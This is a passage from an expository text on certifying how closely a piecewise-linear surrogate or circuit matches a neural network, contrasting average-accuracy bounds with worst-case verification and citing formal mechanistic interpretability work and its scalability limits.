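An accuracy of 95.3 per cent still allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and a bound on the average can rule out a jump on one input in a thousand only if the bound is above 99.9 per cent. The bound applies to the network's accuracy rather than a surrogate's fidelity, but the same kind of proof works for any score with an exact definition. Replacing the true answer with the surrogate's would therefore give a guaranteed minimum for how often the network and the surrogate share the same top answer.

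Ruling out a jump requires a limit on the largest disagreement. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute such limits for circuits, which are parts of a network thought to produce a certain behaviour on their own. They join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input within a small distance of the given examples. The paper reports that circuits selected by other methods through sampling could stop agreeing with the network after even tiny changes to the input.

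A surrogate made of straight-line pieces could replace the circuit in this calculation. For the ten-column jump, an exact verifier would return an input with all ten columns set to "yes", if the region contains one. Exact answers are possible for ReLU networks, but they can take so long to compute that most programs compute approximate bounds instead, which may be too loose to give an answer. Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image networks that are standard in verification research, and Vidal and Ferry say scalability remains a challenge for certification in general. For large networks, the five tests are usually the only practical option. Anyone reporting results from these tests should give the largest disagreement found and the number of queries used to search for it.
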